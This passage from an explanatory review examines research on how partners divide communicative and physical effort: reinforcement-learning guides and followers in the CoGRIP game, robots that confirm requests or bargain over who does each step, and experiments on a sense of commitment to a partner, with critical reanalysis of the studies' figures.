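The learning players retain information from one step to the next, so a follower can remember a description while the guide is silent. The learning guide picks one of 14 intentions, such as "confirm", "left", or a description that mentions colour first, and fixed templates turn that intention into a sentence.

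They learn by proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The players receive their score only when the episode ends. PPO then estimates for each action how much better or worse things went than expected, a number called the advantage. It changes the network to maximise the average of

(new probability of the action ÷ old probability) × advantage,

but stops rewarding the change once the ratio has moved a set distance from 1. With the usual limit of 0.2, an action that had a probability of 10 per cent and turned out well gains nothing from rising above 12 per cent in that update. The limit stops a few lucky episodes from overturning everything the player has learned.

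Each pairing trained for 10 million time steps on the small boards, and the researchers repeated the training from three random starting points. They then tested the players on boards with target pieces that had not been targets in training.

### Guides that steer

The table gives the averages for the 12 by 12 boards. Joint effort, which Sadler and colleagues report per time step, is the average of the two players' efforts. The last column is a rough calculation that multiplies their figure by the average number of steps.

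| Guide | Follower | Success | Steps | Score | Joint effort per step | Joint effort per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Scripted | 100% | 7.16 | 1.75 | 1.36 | 9.7 |
| Scripted | Learning | 50% | 9.30 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 13.6 |
| Learning | Scripted | 100% | 5.19 | 1.79 | 1.51 | 7.8 |
| Already trained, no longer learning | Learning | 99% | 6.15 | 1.73 | 1.77 | 10.9 |
| Already trained, still learning | Already trained, still learning | 96% | 7.20 | 1.63 | 1.71 | 12.3 |
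| Learning from nothing | Learning from nothing | 95% | 8.04 | 1.57 | 1.63 | 13.1 |

The learning guide that practised with the scripted follower got the highest score of all by giving a direction at almost every step. Sadler and colleagues describe this as a strategy that leaves the effort to the guide, and they consider it a drawback that this pair spends more effort per step than the scripted pair.

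Under the game's rules, though, the guide had found the better strategy. The same follower needed about two more steps per episode when the scripted guide described the piece, and the penalty for two steps is as large as the whole saving in the example above. Directions are faster because the follower does not have to search.

Steering may also be easier to learn. The learning follower succeeded on only half of the boards with the scripted guide, whose descriptions it had to connect to colours, shapes and regions of the board. It succeeded on 99 per cent with a trained guide that mostly gave directions, which it could follow by learning little more than which of five words matched which of five actions.

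In a variant of the game, the guide chose single words, such as a colour, a shape or a direction, with a penalty of 1 per word. It again succeeded on every board with the scripted follower, and again did so by steering, giving a word at each step.

The penalty for effort was therefore too small, compared with the penalties for failure and delay, to make describing worthwhile. A designer who wanted guides to speak less could raise the penalty for speaking, but if it were too high, a guide would do better to stay silent and let the follower fail. It might be safer to make descriptions more effective, for example by using a follower that already understands colours and shapes.

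### Whether joint effort fell

Sadler and colleagues conclude that two learning players reduce their joint effort when they play together repeatedly. They base this on a guide and a follower that trained together for 10 million steps after training with other partners. Joint effort per step fell from 1.77 to 1.71. It fell in two of the three training runs, reaching 1.53 in the best one. The guide also gave descriptions and stayed silent more often than before, as expected if the pair was moving towards the in-between strategy.

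Effort per step is a poor measure of joint effort, because a pair can lower it by wasting time. In the four-step example, the steering guide and its follower have a joint effort of 8.5, or about 2.1 per step. If both did nothing for four extra steps, the rate would drop to about 1.1, with the same total effort and a worse score. The scripted pair's rate also differs between the two versions of its guide, although its total effort is about 9.7 per episode with either. The pair averaged 1.46 per step over 6.66 steps with the more talkative version, and 1.26 per step over 7.66 steps with the quieter one.

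Joint effort per episode rose during the further training, from about 10.9 to about 12.3. Success fell from 99 to 96 per cent, and the score, which the training was meant to raise, fell from 1.73 to 1.63. On boards of 27 by 27 tiles, which neither player had trained on, success fell from 93 to 69 per cent. Part of the decline may come from how the researchers chose which version to test. For most pairings, they kept the version that did best on a separate set of boards, but for this one they used the last version of the training run. Joint effort followed the same pattern in the word-by-word variant, barely changing per step (1.25 to 1.24) but rising per episode from about 7.4 to 9.7.

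The per-episode figures also reverse the comparison between the steering pair and the scripted pair, at about 7.8 against 9.7, but this result is less certain. The figures come from multiplying two averages, which is not the same as averaging the totals. A check that works backwards through the score formula from the published scores, success rates and episode lengths gives about 8.8 for the steering pair and 9.5 for the scripted pair, and a rise from 10.5 to 12.1 with further joint training. Rounding could shift each of these numbers by up to 1. The rise with joint training looks fairly solid, but the steering pair's advantage may be small.

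The published figures are also hard to reconcile with the description of the steering guide. If the guide gives a direction and the follower moves at every step, their joint effort should be at least 2 per step under the listed weights, but the published average is 1.51. Either the guide was silent more often than the description suggests, or the program used somewhat different weights. The totals are therefore better for comparing pairs than as exact amounts.

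### Adding efforts does not reward an even split

The score in *Sharing the Cost of Success* depends on the sum of the two players' efforts and has no term for how they divide the work, so 8 and 9 units cost as much as 1 and 16. In the opening section's game, each player's cost grows with the square of its effort, so 8 and 9 units cost 145 in total, while 1 and 16 cost 257. A pair with equal effort costs that wants to keep the combined cost low therefore has a reason to split the work evenly.

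The game's measure of effort also leaves out much of what a follower does. Sadler and colleagues object to a guide that gives one long instruction and then goes silent, because the follower has to work out the rest. But the game counts only the follower's moving and taking, not interpreting a description or planning a route. As a result, the steering guide and its follower divide the effort almost evenly in the four-step example, with 8 units for the guide and 9 for the follower, while the in-between strategy divides it 4 to 9. By this measure, the steering strategy is fairer, although Sadler and colleagues call it one-sided. Counting interpretation would change that and bring the game closer to the card-matching experiment, where matchers did much of the work of settling on a name.

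The game does remove the motive for free-riding, because both players receive the same score and a unit of either player's effort lowers it by the same amount. In the opening section's game, each partner's effort lowered only its own score, and each stopped too early. In CoGRIP, a player gains nothing by shifting work to its partner unless the partner can do it with less effort. When a pair does worse than it could, it is because the players have not learned the better strategy or because each has adapted to a partner that has since changed.

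A model can also penalise a vague message by counting the steps it causes the partner to waste. *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication* (2025) models a signaller that can either walk to an item itself or send a signal so that a receiver walks instead, a choice that CoGRIP's guide never has. The value of walking is the reward minus a penalty for the signaller's steps. The value of signalling is averaged over the items the receiver might go to, weighted by how likely the signal is to send the receiver to each, and includes a penalty for the receiver's steps. An ambiguous signal is worth less because it may send the receiver on a wasted walk. The signaller usually picks the more valuable option, and a parameter sets how reliably it does so.

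### Cautious and eager followers

A guide that adapts to its partner should say less to a follower that needs less help. Sadler, Hakimov and Schlangen (2024) tested this in *Learning Communication Policies for Different Follower Behaviors in a Collaborative Reference Game*, using scripted followers that behaved in different ways. The boards were 21 by 21 tiles, still with a limit of 30 steps, and the follower saw a larger window of 11 by 11 tiles. The guide was a network with about 600,000 parameters, which is tiny compared with language models.

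The followers differed in initiative and confidence. A cautious follower waits when its plan runs out, and takes a piece only when the guide says "take". An eager follower looks for likely pieces by itself and takes one when it thinks it has found the target. The researchers set confidence with a factor between 0.75 and 0.99. The chance that a follower carries out a planned action is this factor raised to the power of the action's place in the plan, with a fixed minimum. If the follower does not carry out the action, it waits. For the third action, a factor of 0.75 gives a chance of about 42 per cent, unless the minimum is higher, and a factor of 0.99 gives 97 per cent.

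Only the guide paid for effort in this study, and the prices were much closer together. Silence cost 0, a confirmation or refusal 1, a direction 1.1 and a description 1.2. The reward was

½·S(steps) + ½·S(guide's effort) + outcome,

with the same S and the same outcome as in CoGRIP. The researchers trained a separate guide for each of the 12 kinds of follower, three times each.

| Average for guides trained with | Success | Steps | Guide's effort per episode | Share of steps in silence |
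|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious followers | 94% | 13.97 | 10.72 | 27% |
| Eager followers | 91% | 13.19 | 8.72 | 34% |

The guides learned when to talk as well as what to say. A guide that described the piece at every step never succeeded with a cautious follower, which kept waiting to be told "take". With eager followers it succeeded 75 per cent of the time, at an effort of 21.09, more than twice that of the trained guides. Guides with cautious followers never learned to say "not this piece", which makes sense because a cautious follower does not approach a piece that the guide hasn't mentioned.

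The evidence that guides say less to eager followers is weaker than the averages suggest. Guides for eager followers spent less effort at four of the six confidence levels and more at the other two. Most of the average gap comes from a factor of 0.85, where guide effort was 14.63 for the cautious follower and 6.15 for the eager one. Without that level, the gap shrinks from 2.0 to about 0.7. With only three training runs for each kind of follower, chance could explain much of the gap.

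The follower's confidence had a weak effect on the guide's behaviour. With cautious followers, guides were silent in 27 per cent of steps at the lowest confidence level, 6 per cent at the second-lowest and 43 per cent at the highest. With eager followers, guides were silent most often at the second-lowest level, in 53 per cent of steps. Sadler and colleagues fitted separate trend lines to the two lowest levels and the four highest. They report that silence rose slightly with confidence among the four highest levels but not among the two lowest. Guides also confirmed less often with more confident followers, with some exceptions.

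Sadler and colleagues say the charge for effort made the guides less talkative. That is plausible, but they compared the trained guides only with one that was always silent and one that always gave descriptions. A comparison with a guide trained without the charge would have tested the explanation more directly.

The effort charged for descriptions and directions may also have shaped the guides' style. The guides in this study used descriptions in 53 per cent of steps and directions in 9 per cent, almost the opposite of the steering guide in CoGRIP. A description counted as 9 per cent more effort than a direction here and 50 per cent more in CoGRIP. The boards, the followers and the size of the window also differed, so the studies don't show how much of the difference in style is due to these charges.

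The 12 followers were meant to represent one partner at different moments, hesitant at first and more independent after some practice. But each guide worked with only one of them. It had a million time steps to adjust to a partner that never changed, and it was tested after training ended. This is adaptation on the slowest of the three timescales in the opening section. To adapt during a conversation, a guide would have to detect within a few steps that its partner was eager, and talk less from then on. The guide's memory could in principle support that if it trained with a mixture of followers.

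### Later work with language models and people

Neither of the 2024 studies used human partners, and the scripted followers may be easier to steer than people. A person given a command at every step might find it tiresome or stop paying attention to the board. Sadler's doctoral thesis also concerns learning with simulated partners in a game of this kind (Universität Potsdam, 2025).

An earlier study by the same group, *Yes, this Way!* (Sadler, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2023), trained a follower with a scripted teacher. The follower did better when the teacher commented on its actions than when the teacher gave only the first instruction. That study looked at the follower's success, and CoGRIP then added a penalty for the comments.

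The group's more recent training work uses language models, which have already learned words such as "left" and "green". Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025), in *Playpen*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on the scores of seven word and picture games, including one where a player describes a word without using certain other words. In the most successful method, the model played both sides of the same game eight times, and training made the moves from the better-scoring attempts more likely. On eight new games, its score rose from 24.6 to 33.9 out of 100. Training it to copy other models' successful games helped more on the practised games but lowered its score on the new ones to 22.5. The scores mostly measure whether the players follow the rules and succeed. Unlike CoGRIP's, they do not penalise each player's effort, so the training gives little incentive to divide the work well.

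People who can choose their own roles often divide the work more evenly than CoGRIP's rules allow. In *A Dialogue Game for Eliciting Balanced Collaboration* (Jeknić, Schlangen and Koller, 2024), two players see the same room, but its five movable objects are in different places on each screen. The players have to put each object in the same spot on both screens, but they can't see each other's screen and can communicate only by chat. Neither player starts with the answer, because the correct spots are whichever ones they agree on.

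In 33 per cent of the 73 two-round games, both rounds had a leader, though not always the same one. In 37 per cent, the players took turns making suggestions. Pairs moved from having a leader to taking turns in 19 per cent of games, and from taking turns to having a leader in 11 per cent. To measure the imbalance between players, Jeknić and colleagues multiplied each player's average message length by a weight that grows with that player's share of the messages. A player who sends 60 per cent of the messages gets a weight of about 0.55, and the partner gets 0.45. In pairs with a leader, the difference between the two players' weighted message lengths grew from 1.5 in the first round to 2.4 in the second. In pairs that took turns, it shrank from 1.2 to 1.0.

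Pairs with a leader scored lower than the others, but sharing the work may not have caused the better scores. In many of the pairs that began with a leader and later took turns, one player had not understood the task at first or was reluctant to write, so the other had to take over. Some of the pairs that kept a leader may have had the same trouble for longer. The task also favours turn-taking because both players have the same amount of information. In CoGRIP, where only the guide knows the target, an even exchange of suggestions would be pointless.

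Jeknić and colleagues also had ten people play with a simple agent based on GPT-3.5, a language model already dated at the time. These pairs averaged 84 points out of 100, well below human pairs with a leader. The agent asked for instructions at the start and then only followed them, so the person had to decide where everything went.

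## A robot that confirms its understanding before acting

In CoGRIP, a confirmation was worth the effort only if it prevented a mistake or a delay. A person who gives instructions to a real robot faces a similar trade-off. If the robot has understood, the person doesn't need to be asked "Do you want me to shake the test tube?" If it has misunderstood and acts at once, the person has to notice the error, undo it and explain again. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026) had 32 people work with a robot that either asked for confirmation or acted at once, and surveyed them on how much effort the work took.

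### Four versions of one robot

The robot, Tiago, has a wheeled base, a head and an arm, and it faced the participant across a table. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose its words and actions. The robot had four versions, each with a different set of instructions for GPT-4o. Each participant met only one version, which left eight people per version. The table comparing the versions shows how each responded to a hint that it should shake a test tube.

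| | Understands correctly | Misunderstands |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms first | "Do you want me to shake the test tube?" | "Did we do it wrong? Should we start over?" |
| Acts at once | "Got it. I'll shake the test tube." | "Sounds like we did it wrong. Let's start over." |

The versions that acted at once announced what they were doing but didn't wait for an answer. They also repeated the participant's own names for objects, while the confirming versions used precise descriptions, so some of the difference between them could come from the wording. The misunderstandings were deliberate but plausible, such as taking "Can you...?" as a question about Tiago's abilities.

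Every participant did two tasks, in varying order. In the stocking task, they told Tiago where to put 3D-printed food on a plan of a shop's shelves. In the medical task, they prepared a pretend injection for a critically ill patient, with a timer counting down from ten minutes. Thirty participants said they noticed the difference in stakes, but six of them said it didn't affect how they felt because they knew it was a simulation.

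People phrase requests in their own ways, so a second robot, a talking head called Diego, made three scripted requests while the participant watched. If Tiago got a request wrong, Diego corrected Tiago. After each of these exchanges, participants rated their mutual understanding with Tiago from 1 to 5. After each task, they rated how much effort they and Tiago had each put into communicating, from 1 ("none at all") to 5 ("a great deal"). Effort here therefore means reported effort, and the measures did not include the number of words or corrections.

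### What people found tiring

Participants felt they had a mutual understanding with Tiago when it interpreted requests correctly, and most of their ratings were near one end of the scale or the other. Whether Tiago confirmed its understanding before acting made no clear difference to these ratings.

The table compares people's own effort across conditions. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model has no natural units, so the table uses the stocking task with a correct robot that acted at once as its zero point. The other figures are sums of the published estimates, assuming the software's default coding.

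| Version of Tiago | Person's effort, stocking | Person's effort, medical |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, acts at once | 0 | 0.3 |
| Correct, confirms first | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Wrong, confirms first | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Wrong, acts at once | 3.9 | 4.6 |

On these estimates, confirming added to people's effort when Tiago was right but reduced it by a larger amount when Tiago was wrong. Participants thought Tiago put in the most effort when it asked and had misunderstood, though Zhang and colleagues call that result only suggestive.

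The interviews help explain the pattern. One participant whose robot understood correctly and confirmed before acting sometimes "just wanted to press a skip button", and another tried to make confirmation unnecessary by giving very precise instructions. When the robot misunderstood and acted without confirming, people had to work out from its movements whether it had understood them. One of them took over the checking, asking Tiago which box held 30 grams of powder before asking it to move the box.

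Several people welcomed confirmation in the medical task. A participant whose robot kept asking and kept getting it wrong still thought a hospital needs this kind of care. Another, whose robot had acted at once and been right, would have liked it to ask before mixing the test tube again. Some of these opinions are about versions that people only heard the interviewer describe at the end.

### Standard errors that are too small

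The statistics support this account much less than the published p-values suggest. A standard error is roughly how much an estimate would vary if the researchers repeated the study with new participants. In the model of people's own effort, four estimates have a standard error of exactly 0.002: those for confirming, high stakes, the combination of the two, and previous experience of physical teamwork. The other three standard errors range from 0.8 to 1.9.

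Ratings from 32 people can't be that precise. The model of Tiago's effort has the same participants and predictors, and its four corresponding standard errors range from 0.4 to 1.4. The R Project (2023) published test output for the same software package, using ratings of wine, with standard errors of about 0.5 and 0.6. Another R Project test triggers a warning that the parameters are "not uniquely determined", meaning that more than one set of estimates fits the data equally well. A similar problem may have occurred here.

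If the standard error for confirming were 1.44, as it is in the model of Tiago's effort, the estimate of 1.2 would have a p-value of about 0.4 instead of less than 0.001. The other three estimates would be even harder to distinguish from zero. Two of the study's claims, that confirming adds to people's effort and that it adds less when the stakes are high, would lose their statistical support and rest only on the interviews.

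One result for people's own effort has an ordinary standard error and is still statistically significant. When Tiago acted at once, people reported more effort if it was wrong than if it was right (p = 0.016). The result is believable, but it compares eight people with eight others and comes from the same suspect model.

The design also leaves out the most useful case, a robot that is usually right but occasionally wrong. Real robots are more likely to behave this way, and that is when the choice between asking and acting is difficult. Tiago was built either to understand or to misunderstand, so participants could soon tell which kind of robot they had.

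### When a question is worth its effort

Zhang and colleagues propose a principle of balanced communication effort, in which partners share effort and adjust it to the situation, instead of always minimising it or leaving it to the robot. They present the principle as an extension of least collaborative effort, the idea that partners minimise their combined effort. They recommend that a robot confirm its understanding when a mistake could do serious harm, even if its interpretations are accurate. When little is at stake and the robot is confident, it should usually act without confirming.

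A simple rule gives much the same advice. Write p for the chance that the robot has misunderstood, R for the cost of repairing the error, and c for the cost of confirming. If confirming always prevents the error, the robot should confirm when

p × R > c.

Suppose the robot misunderstands 5 per cent of requests, and a question and its answer take 5 seconds.

| Task | Cost of repairing an error | Expected cost of acting at once | Cost of confirming | Better choice |
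|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocking a shelf | 20 seconds | 1 second | 5 seconds | Act |
| Preparing an injection | 600 seconds | 30 seconds | 5 seconds | Confirm |

The robot should confirm in the stocking task only if it misunderstands more than 25 per cent of requests. In the medical task, it should confirm if it misunderstands more than about 0.8 per cent.

This example is consistent with least collaborative effort, because the ten minutes spent preparing another injection also count as effort. A designer would have to add harm to the patient to R, since harm is not effort. But the older theory already accounted for stakes, because it requires partners to understand each other only well enough for their current purpose. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of a man arranging to meet a friend. He needs stronger evidence that he has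 been understood if he hates being stood up in public.

Balanced effort would be a separate principle from minimising joint effort if people valued sharing the work for its own sake. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this reading because participants in the medical task liked being asked even when Tiago had been right every time. But those participants couldn't know that Tiago would be right the next time, and even a small chance of error justifies a question if the outcome could be bad enough. Even someone who cared only about their own effort would want to be asked, since they would have to repair the damage. A better test would be a high-stakes task in which people can undo any error instantly. If they still preferred to be asked, the expected consequences of errors could not fully explain the preference. Until someone runs that test, the simpler reading is that people minimise joint effort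 and take the consequences of mistakes into account.

People seem to consider both how uncertain they are and how serious a mistake would be, though not in the proportions the rule implies. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people scenarios such as a friend asking for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Participants rated how likely they were to ask which cabinet, or to open one without asking, on scales from 0 to 100. In the high-stakes scenarios, a mistake could mean breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

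Going from one possible action to two raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, and going from two to three did not raise it further. Higher stakes raised it by about 4.5 points. The rule also predicts that doubt should matter far more when mistakes are serious, but going from one possible action to two raised the rating by 21 points in the high-stakes scenarios and 19 in the low-stakes ones. People may ask whenever they are unsure and make only a small allowance for the consequences. However, participants were rating imagined situations and faced no consequences for mistakes.

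A robot that follows the rule needs a reasonable estimate of p, and the person's answer may not settle the matter. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, work through a case in which a simulated robot arm has failed at a task and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. They measure costs in retries. The right repair costs 1, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is right 80 per cent of the time, useless 15 per cent and wrong 5 per cent. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability d, the expected costs are

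- acting: d × 1 + (1 − d) × 11 = 11 − 10d
- asking: 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10d) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5d

A robot that is right 40 per cent of the time should ask before acting, because asking takes 5.4 units of effort and acting without asking takes 7.0. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, it should act without asking, which takes 3.0 units, while asking takes 4.8. The two options take equal effort when the robot is right about 59 per cent of the time. If a question takes 10 units, it is never worth asking.

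Pathak and Krishna then gave this choice to six fairly small open vision-language models. The models did not adjust how often they asked when the penalty for asking changed fourfold, and their stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. Zhang and colleagues' advice to ask when confidence is low therefore works only if someone has checked the robot's confidence against its past accuracy. Pathak and Krishna recommend using measured accuracy instead of stated confidence.

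Two other systems vary the penalties. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the penalty for interrupting is high just after a question and then falls, so the robot is less likely to ask again straight away. The software assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) considers whether the user can correct its action afterwards. If so, acting first may be better.

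### Bargaining over who does each step

A robot that understands a request perfectly may still be unable to carry it out, and then it has to get the person to do some of the work. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MICoBot, a system built for another Tiago robot. MICoBot lets the robot and the person discuss aloud who will do each step of a household job, and either can make or refuse a proposal.

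MICoBot measures effort in time. For the robot, a small neural network predicts how long each step will take, based on about 100 simulated attempts per action, with a failed attempt counted as the maximum time allowed. For the person, a language model estimates how long the step takes with everything within reach, and the system adds walking time at 1.4 metres per second. It assumes that the person never fails. The cost of giving a step to each partner is then

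- robot: expected time
- person: 10 × expected time ÷ chance that the person agrees to help

The researchers chose the factor of 10 because they consider a person's time worth more than a robot's. It is an effort cost as defined in the opening section.

Suppose that putting tissue paper in a gift box would take the person 15 seconds and the robot 300, allowing for the robot's failures, and that each second of the person's time counts as 10 of the robot's. If the person has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to do the step, the weighted time for giving it to them is 10 × 15 ÷ 0.8, or about 188 seconds. This is less than 300, so the robot asks for help. If the chance drops to 30 per cent, the weighted time rises to 500 seconds and the robot tries the step itself.

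A language model estimates the person's willingness from the mood of the conversation so far. In one session, the estimate fell to 5 per cent after two refusals. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80 per cent. A "thank you" could also raise it. Across 33 estimates, the average error was 11 percentage points. But the researchers measured error against the share of requests the person had accepted so far, which may not predict the next answer.

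The robot plans in three stages. First, GPT-4o turns what the person has said into program code, including any conditions, such as requiring the robot to fetch the scissors. A planner then compares every division of the remaining steps that meets those conditions and picks the one that takes the least effort. If none is possible, the planner drops the most recent condition and the robot explains what it can't do. Finally, the robot either carries out its step or speaks, for example to ask for help or offer to split the work.

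In one session, the robot asked a participant to cut open a package. The participant replied that there were no scissors on the table, then said the robot should fetch them and do the cutting as well. The robot offered to fetch them but said it couldn't cut, and the participant agreed.

### Whether bargaining saved human effort

Eighteen people each did one of three jobs twice, once with MICoBot and once with a language model that divided the steps without MICoBot's planner. The jobs were opening a package and pouring its contents into a bowl, assembling a toy car, and packing a gift box. Participants sat on a couch and could do their own work in the meantime.

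| Average per session | MICoBot | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Whole job completed | 78% | 28% |
| Steps completed | 94% | 58% |
| Share of steps done by the person | 40% | 18% |
| Person's effort, in seconds | 94 | 23 |
| Requests for help | 2.9 | 0.9 |

MICoBot got more done partly because people did more work. But the robot could not do one of the five steps with the package, four of the eight with the car and three of the eight with the gift box, or about 36 per cent on average, so a 40 per cent share for the person is close to the minimum needed to finish the jobs. People's share was lower with the language model mostly because of failures. The model had information about which skills the robot had but not how well they worked, and in the gift-box sessions it kept assigning the robot jobs such as fitting the lid or cutting tape. Seventy-eight per cent of participants preferred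 MICoBot, even though they had to do more with it.

Bargaining also seemed to make people more willing to help. They accepted 55 per cent of MICoBot's requests at first and 86 per cent after discussion, while acceptance of the language model's requests rose only from 70 to 75 per cent. The comparison can't separate the effect of talking from that of having information about what the robot can do, because MICoBot had both advantages.

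Simulated people allowed Yu and colleagues to remove one part of the system at a time. Each version did the package job 80 times.

| Version | Jobs completed out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 51 |
| No estimate of willingness | 50 |
| Only the robot can start a conversation | 46 |
| Only the person can start a conversation | 4 |

The robot's ability to ask for help accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Estimating the person's willingness to help added only one success, but it also cut their share of the work from 28 to 25 per cent. The estimate might matter more on a longer job, where a robot that keeps asking an unwilling person for help could become a nuisance.

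The way MICoBot uses that estimate also gives people a reason to refuse. In a demonstration with a simulated person, the planner was set to give human effort a low weight, so it first assigned all five steps to the person. After one refusal, it moved three of them to the robot. This helps a person who is busy, but it also rewards free-riding by someone who simply prefers not to help, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Dividing by the chance of agreement also counts each refused request as if it took the person as long as doing the step, when saying no takes a second or two.

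The formula leaves out the effort of communicating, which Zhang and colleagues asked about. Yu and colleagues reduce that effort in another way, by having the robot discuss groups of steps instead of single ones, and they acknowledge that time is a crude measure of effort. The omission matters when the robot misunderstands. In one gift-box session, a participant asked it to lift the toy car so that they could flatten the tissue paper underneath. The robot asked for help with the lid. When the participant repeated the request, it apologised that it couldn't wrap the ribbons. The participant gave up on the paper and put the lid on. A confirming question would have exposed the misunderstanding sooner, though MICoBot couldn't have acted on such a detailed request even if it had understood.

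## How seeing a partner's effort changes one's own

The household robot in the previous section estimated a person's willingness to help, which may depend on how hard their partner seems to be working. Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, imagine two factory workers, Polly and Pam, who always smoke together on a balcony during their break, though they never agreed to. Polly may feel more obliged to turn up if Pam has to climb five flights of stairs to get there than if she only has to walk down the hall.

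A person with what psychologists call a sense of commitment keeps contributing despite boredom or temptation, partly because they believe a partner is counting on them. This could sustain cooperation where self-interest would not. In the opening section's game, a person whose partner works harder has less left to do and cuts back. Someone who feels committed might work harder instead.

### A slider, some coins and a partner solving puzzles

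Chennells and Michael (2018), in *Effort and performance in a cooperative activity*, tested how seeing a partner's effort changes one's own at the University of Warwick. Participants came in groups of four and expected to be paired with one of the other three. One player would unlock each round by deciphering a captcha, the distorted text that websites use to block bots. The other would then play for points, which the two would share equally. Every participant was actually assigned to play for points, and a program played the partner.

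Before each round, the participant saw the partner's difficulty rating for the captcha, then watched asterisks appear as the partner seemed to work on it, with human-like delays and mistakes. The captcha was easy in the low-effort condition and hard in the high-effort condition. The participant then pressed the space bar repeatedly to push a line across the screen, and each press moved the line less the further it had gone. Occasionally a coin appeared for one second, and the participant caught it with another key. Coins rose in value from 10 to 60 points during a round, so the pair earned most if the participant kept going. But participants could quit a round at any time and wait for the partner to unlock a new one. They had 30 minutes to play and earned between £6 and £12.

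| Median per round | Easy captcha | Hard captcha | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins that appeared | 3.60 | 4.25 | 0.47 |
| Seconds before quitting | 126 | 144 | 0.31 |
| Presses of the space bar | 759 | 848 | 0.32 |
| Presses after the last coin | 68.5 | 60.7 | −0.37 |

By convention, an r of 0.3 is a medium effect and 0.5 a large one. All four differences were statistically significant. Chennells and Michael had predicted the last one because they expected a committed player who is losing interest to hold on until one more coin appears and then quit. Participants worked longer after a hard captcha, but they did not press faster or react more quickly. They caught more than 99 per cent of the coins in both conditions, so they had little room to improve.

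The partner finished working before each round began, and their work had no effect on the coins. A player who wanted only to save effort, whether their own or the pair's, would have ignored it. The result therefore suggests a motive that the game in the opening section leaves out.

The analysis included only 27 people. Chennells and Michael excluded 13 others, most of whom had presumably quit too few rounds to give reliable averages. In a session of fixed length, the people who persist longest in each round complete the fewest rounds, so the exclusions may have removed some of the most committed players.

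### When the partner is a program or a robot

*Investing in Commitment* (Székely and Michael, 2018) tested a partner described as a computer, which Chennells and Michael did not. It used a two-player version of the video game Snake. The participant steered the snake left and right, the partner steered it up and down, and together they collected apples that appeared more and more slowly. Participants earned nothing for the apples and decided when to end each round. Before each round, the partner solved a captcha, which took 4 seconds for 3 characters or 16 seconds for 12. The partner was always a program, but the researchers described it as a person in one experiment and as an algorithm in another. In a third experiment, participants solved the captchas themselves.

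In *The Perception of a Robot Partner's Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment*, Székely, Powell and colleagues (2019) then ran the game with participants who were told that their partner was iCub, a humanoid robot in Italy. Participants never met the robot, but they watched two videos in which it appeared to practise the game and the captchas. The researchers had added the sound of typing to the videos.

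| Who seemed to solve the captchas | Seconds played after a short captcha | Seconds played after a long captcha | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 78.3 | 85.5 | 0.48 |
| A humanoid robot | 74.0 | 83.5 | 0.54 |
| An algorithm | 98.1 | 99.1 | 0.10 |
| The participant | 85.3 | 82.7 | −0.11 |

Each row is based on data from 26 people, and a d of 0.5 is conventionally considered a medium effect. Only the first two differences were statistically significant. Taken at face value, these results suggest that seeing a robot's effort changes people's own effort much as seeing a person's does, while seeing an algorithm's has no effect.

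That contrast is uncertain because participants were not randomly assigned to a robot or an algorithm. The robot experiment took place in Warwick and the algorithm experiment in Budapest. A rough test based on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.05 for the difference between the robot and the algorithm, and about 0.1 for the difference between the person and the algorithm. Participants paired with the algorithm played longer than those with other partners, whichever captcha they had seen, although other studies find that people put in less effort alongside a capable machine. If the contrast is real, it could be due to iCub's body, its face or its human-like movements, which the experiment did not vary separately.

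The most recent test with the same captcha animations found no clear effect. In *True grit* (Székely, McEllin and colleagues, 2026), participants pressed a key for every digit except 3. People tend to slow down after a mistake in this tedious task, which the researchers took as a sign of renewed concentration. The researchers expected more slowing when the partner had solved a long captcha. The difference was about 14 milliseconds and not statistically significant (p = 0.29). The study had only 29 usable participants instead of the planned 37, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

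An unplanned analysis of individual trials did find more slowing, but the partner's effort explained only about 0.2 per cent of the variation. The analysis also assumed that the partner's effort affects everyone equally, which makes a chance finding more likely. The study measured concentration after mistakes, not persistence, so it casts more doubt on one account of how commitment works than on the earlier results.

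### Unwilling or unable to adapt

Adjusting to a partner also takes effort. McEllin, Felber and Michael (2022), in *The fruits of our labour*, asked whether people reward this effort or simply like partners who behave similarly to them.

In the first experiment of one study, 56 people tried to drum in time with a partner in the next room. A metronome started the two at different speeds, so at least one of them had to adjust. Each participant drummed with a "blue" and a "green" partner, both played by the same assistant. The assistant could hear the participant only when playing one of these partners, and so adapted only in that role. Half of the participants believed that both partners could hear them, so the partner who stayed out of time seemed unwilling to adapt. The other half believed that neither partner could hear them, so the same partner seemed unable to adapt.

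Participants then charged an on-screen battery by pressing the space bar, which earned points for one of the partners and nothing for themselves. Charging took more presses as the battery filled, and participants could stop at any time. They did this eight times for each partner.

A second experiment, with 52 people, replaced drumming with a matching game. The participant and the partner each chose one of three striped patches, aiming for the same slant. Two matches were possible, but one was hard for the participant because two of their patches looked almost alike. The partner, now a program, usually chose either the match that was easy for the participant or the hard one. Again, half of the participants believed their partner could see their patches, and half believed the partner could not.

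| Task | What participants believed | Presses for the adaptive partner | Presses for the unadaptive partner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drumming | Partners could adapt | 256 | 203 | 53 |
| Drumming | Partners could not adapt | 235 | 217 | 18 |
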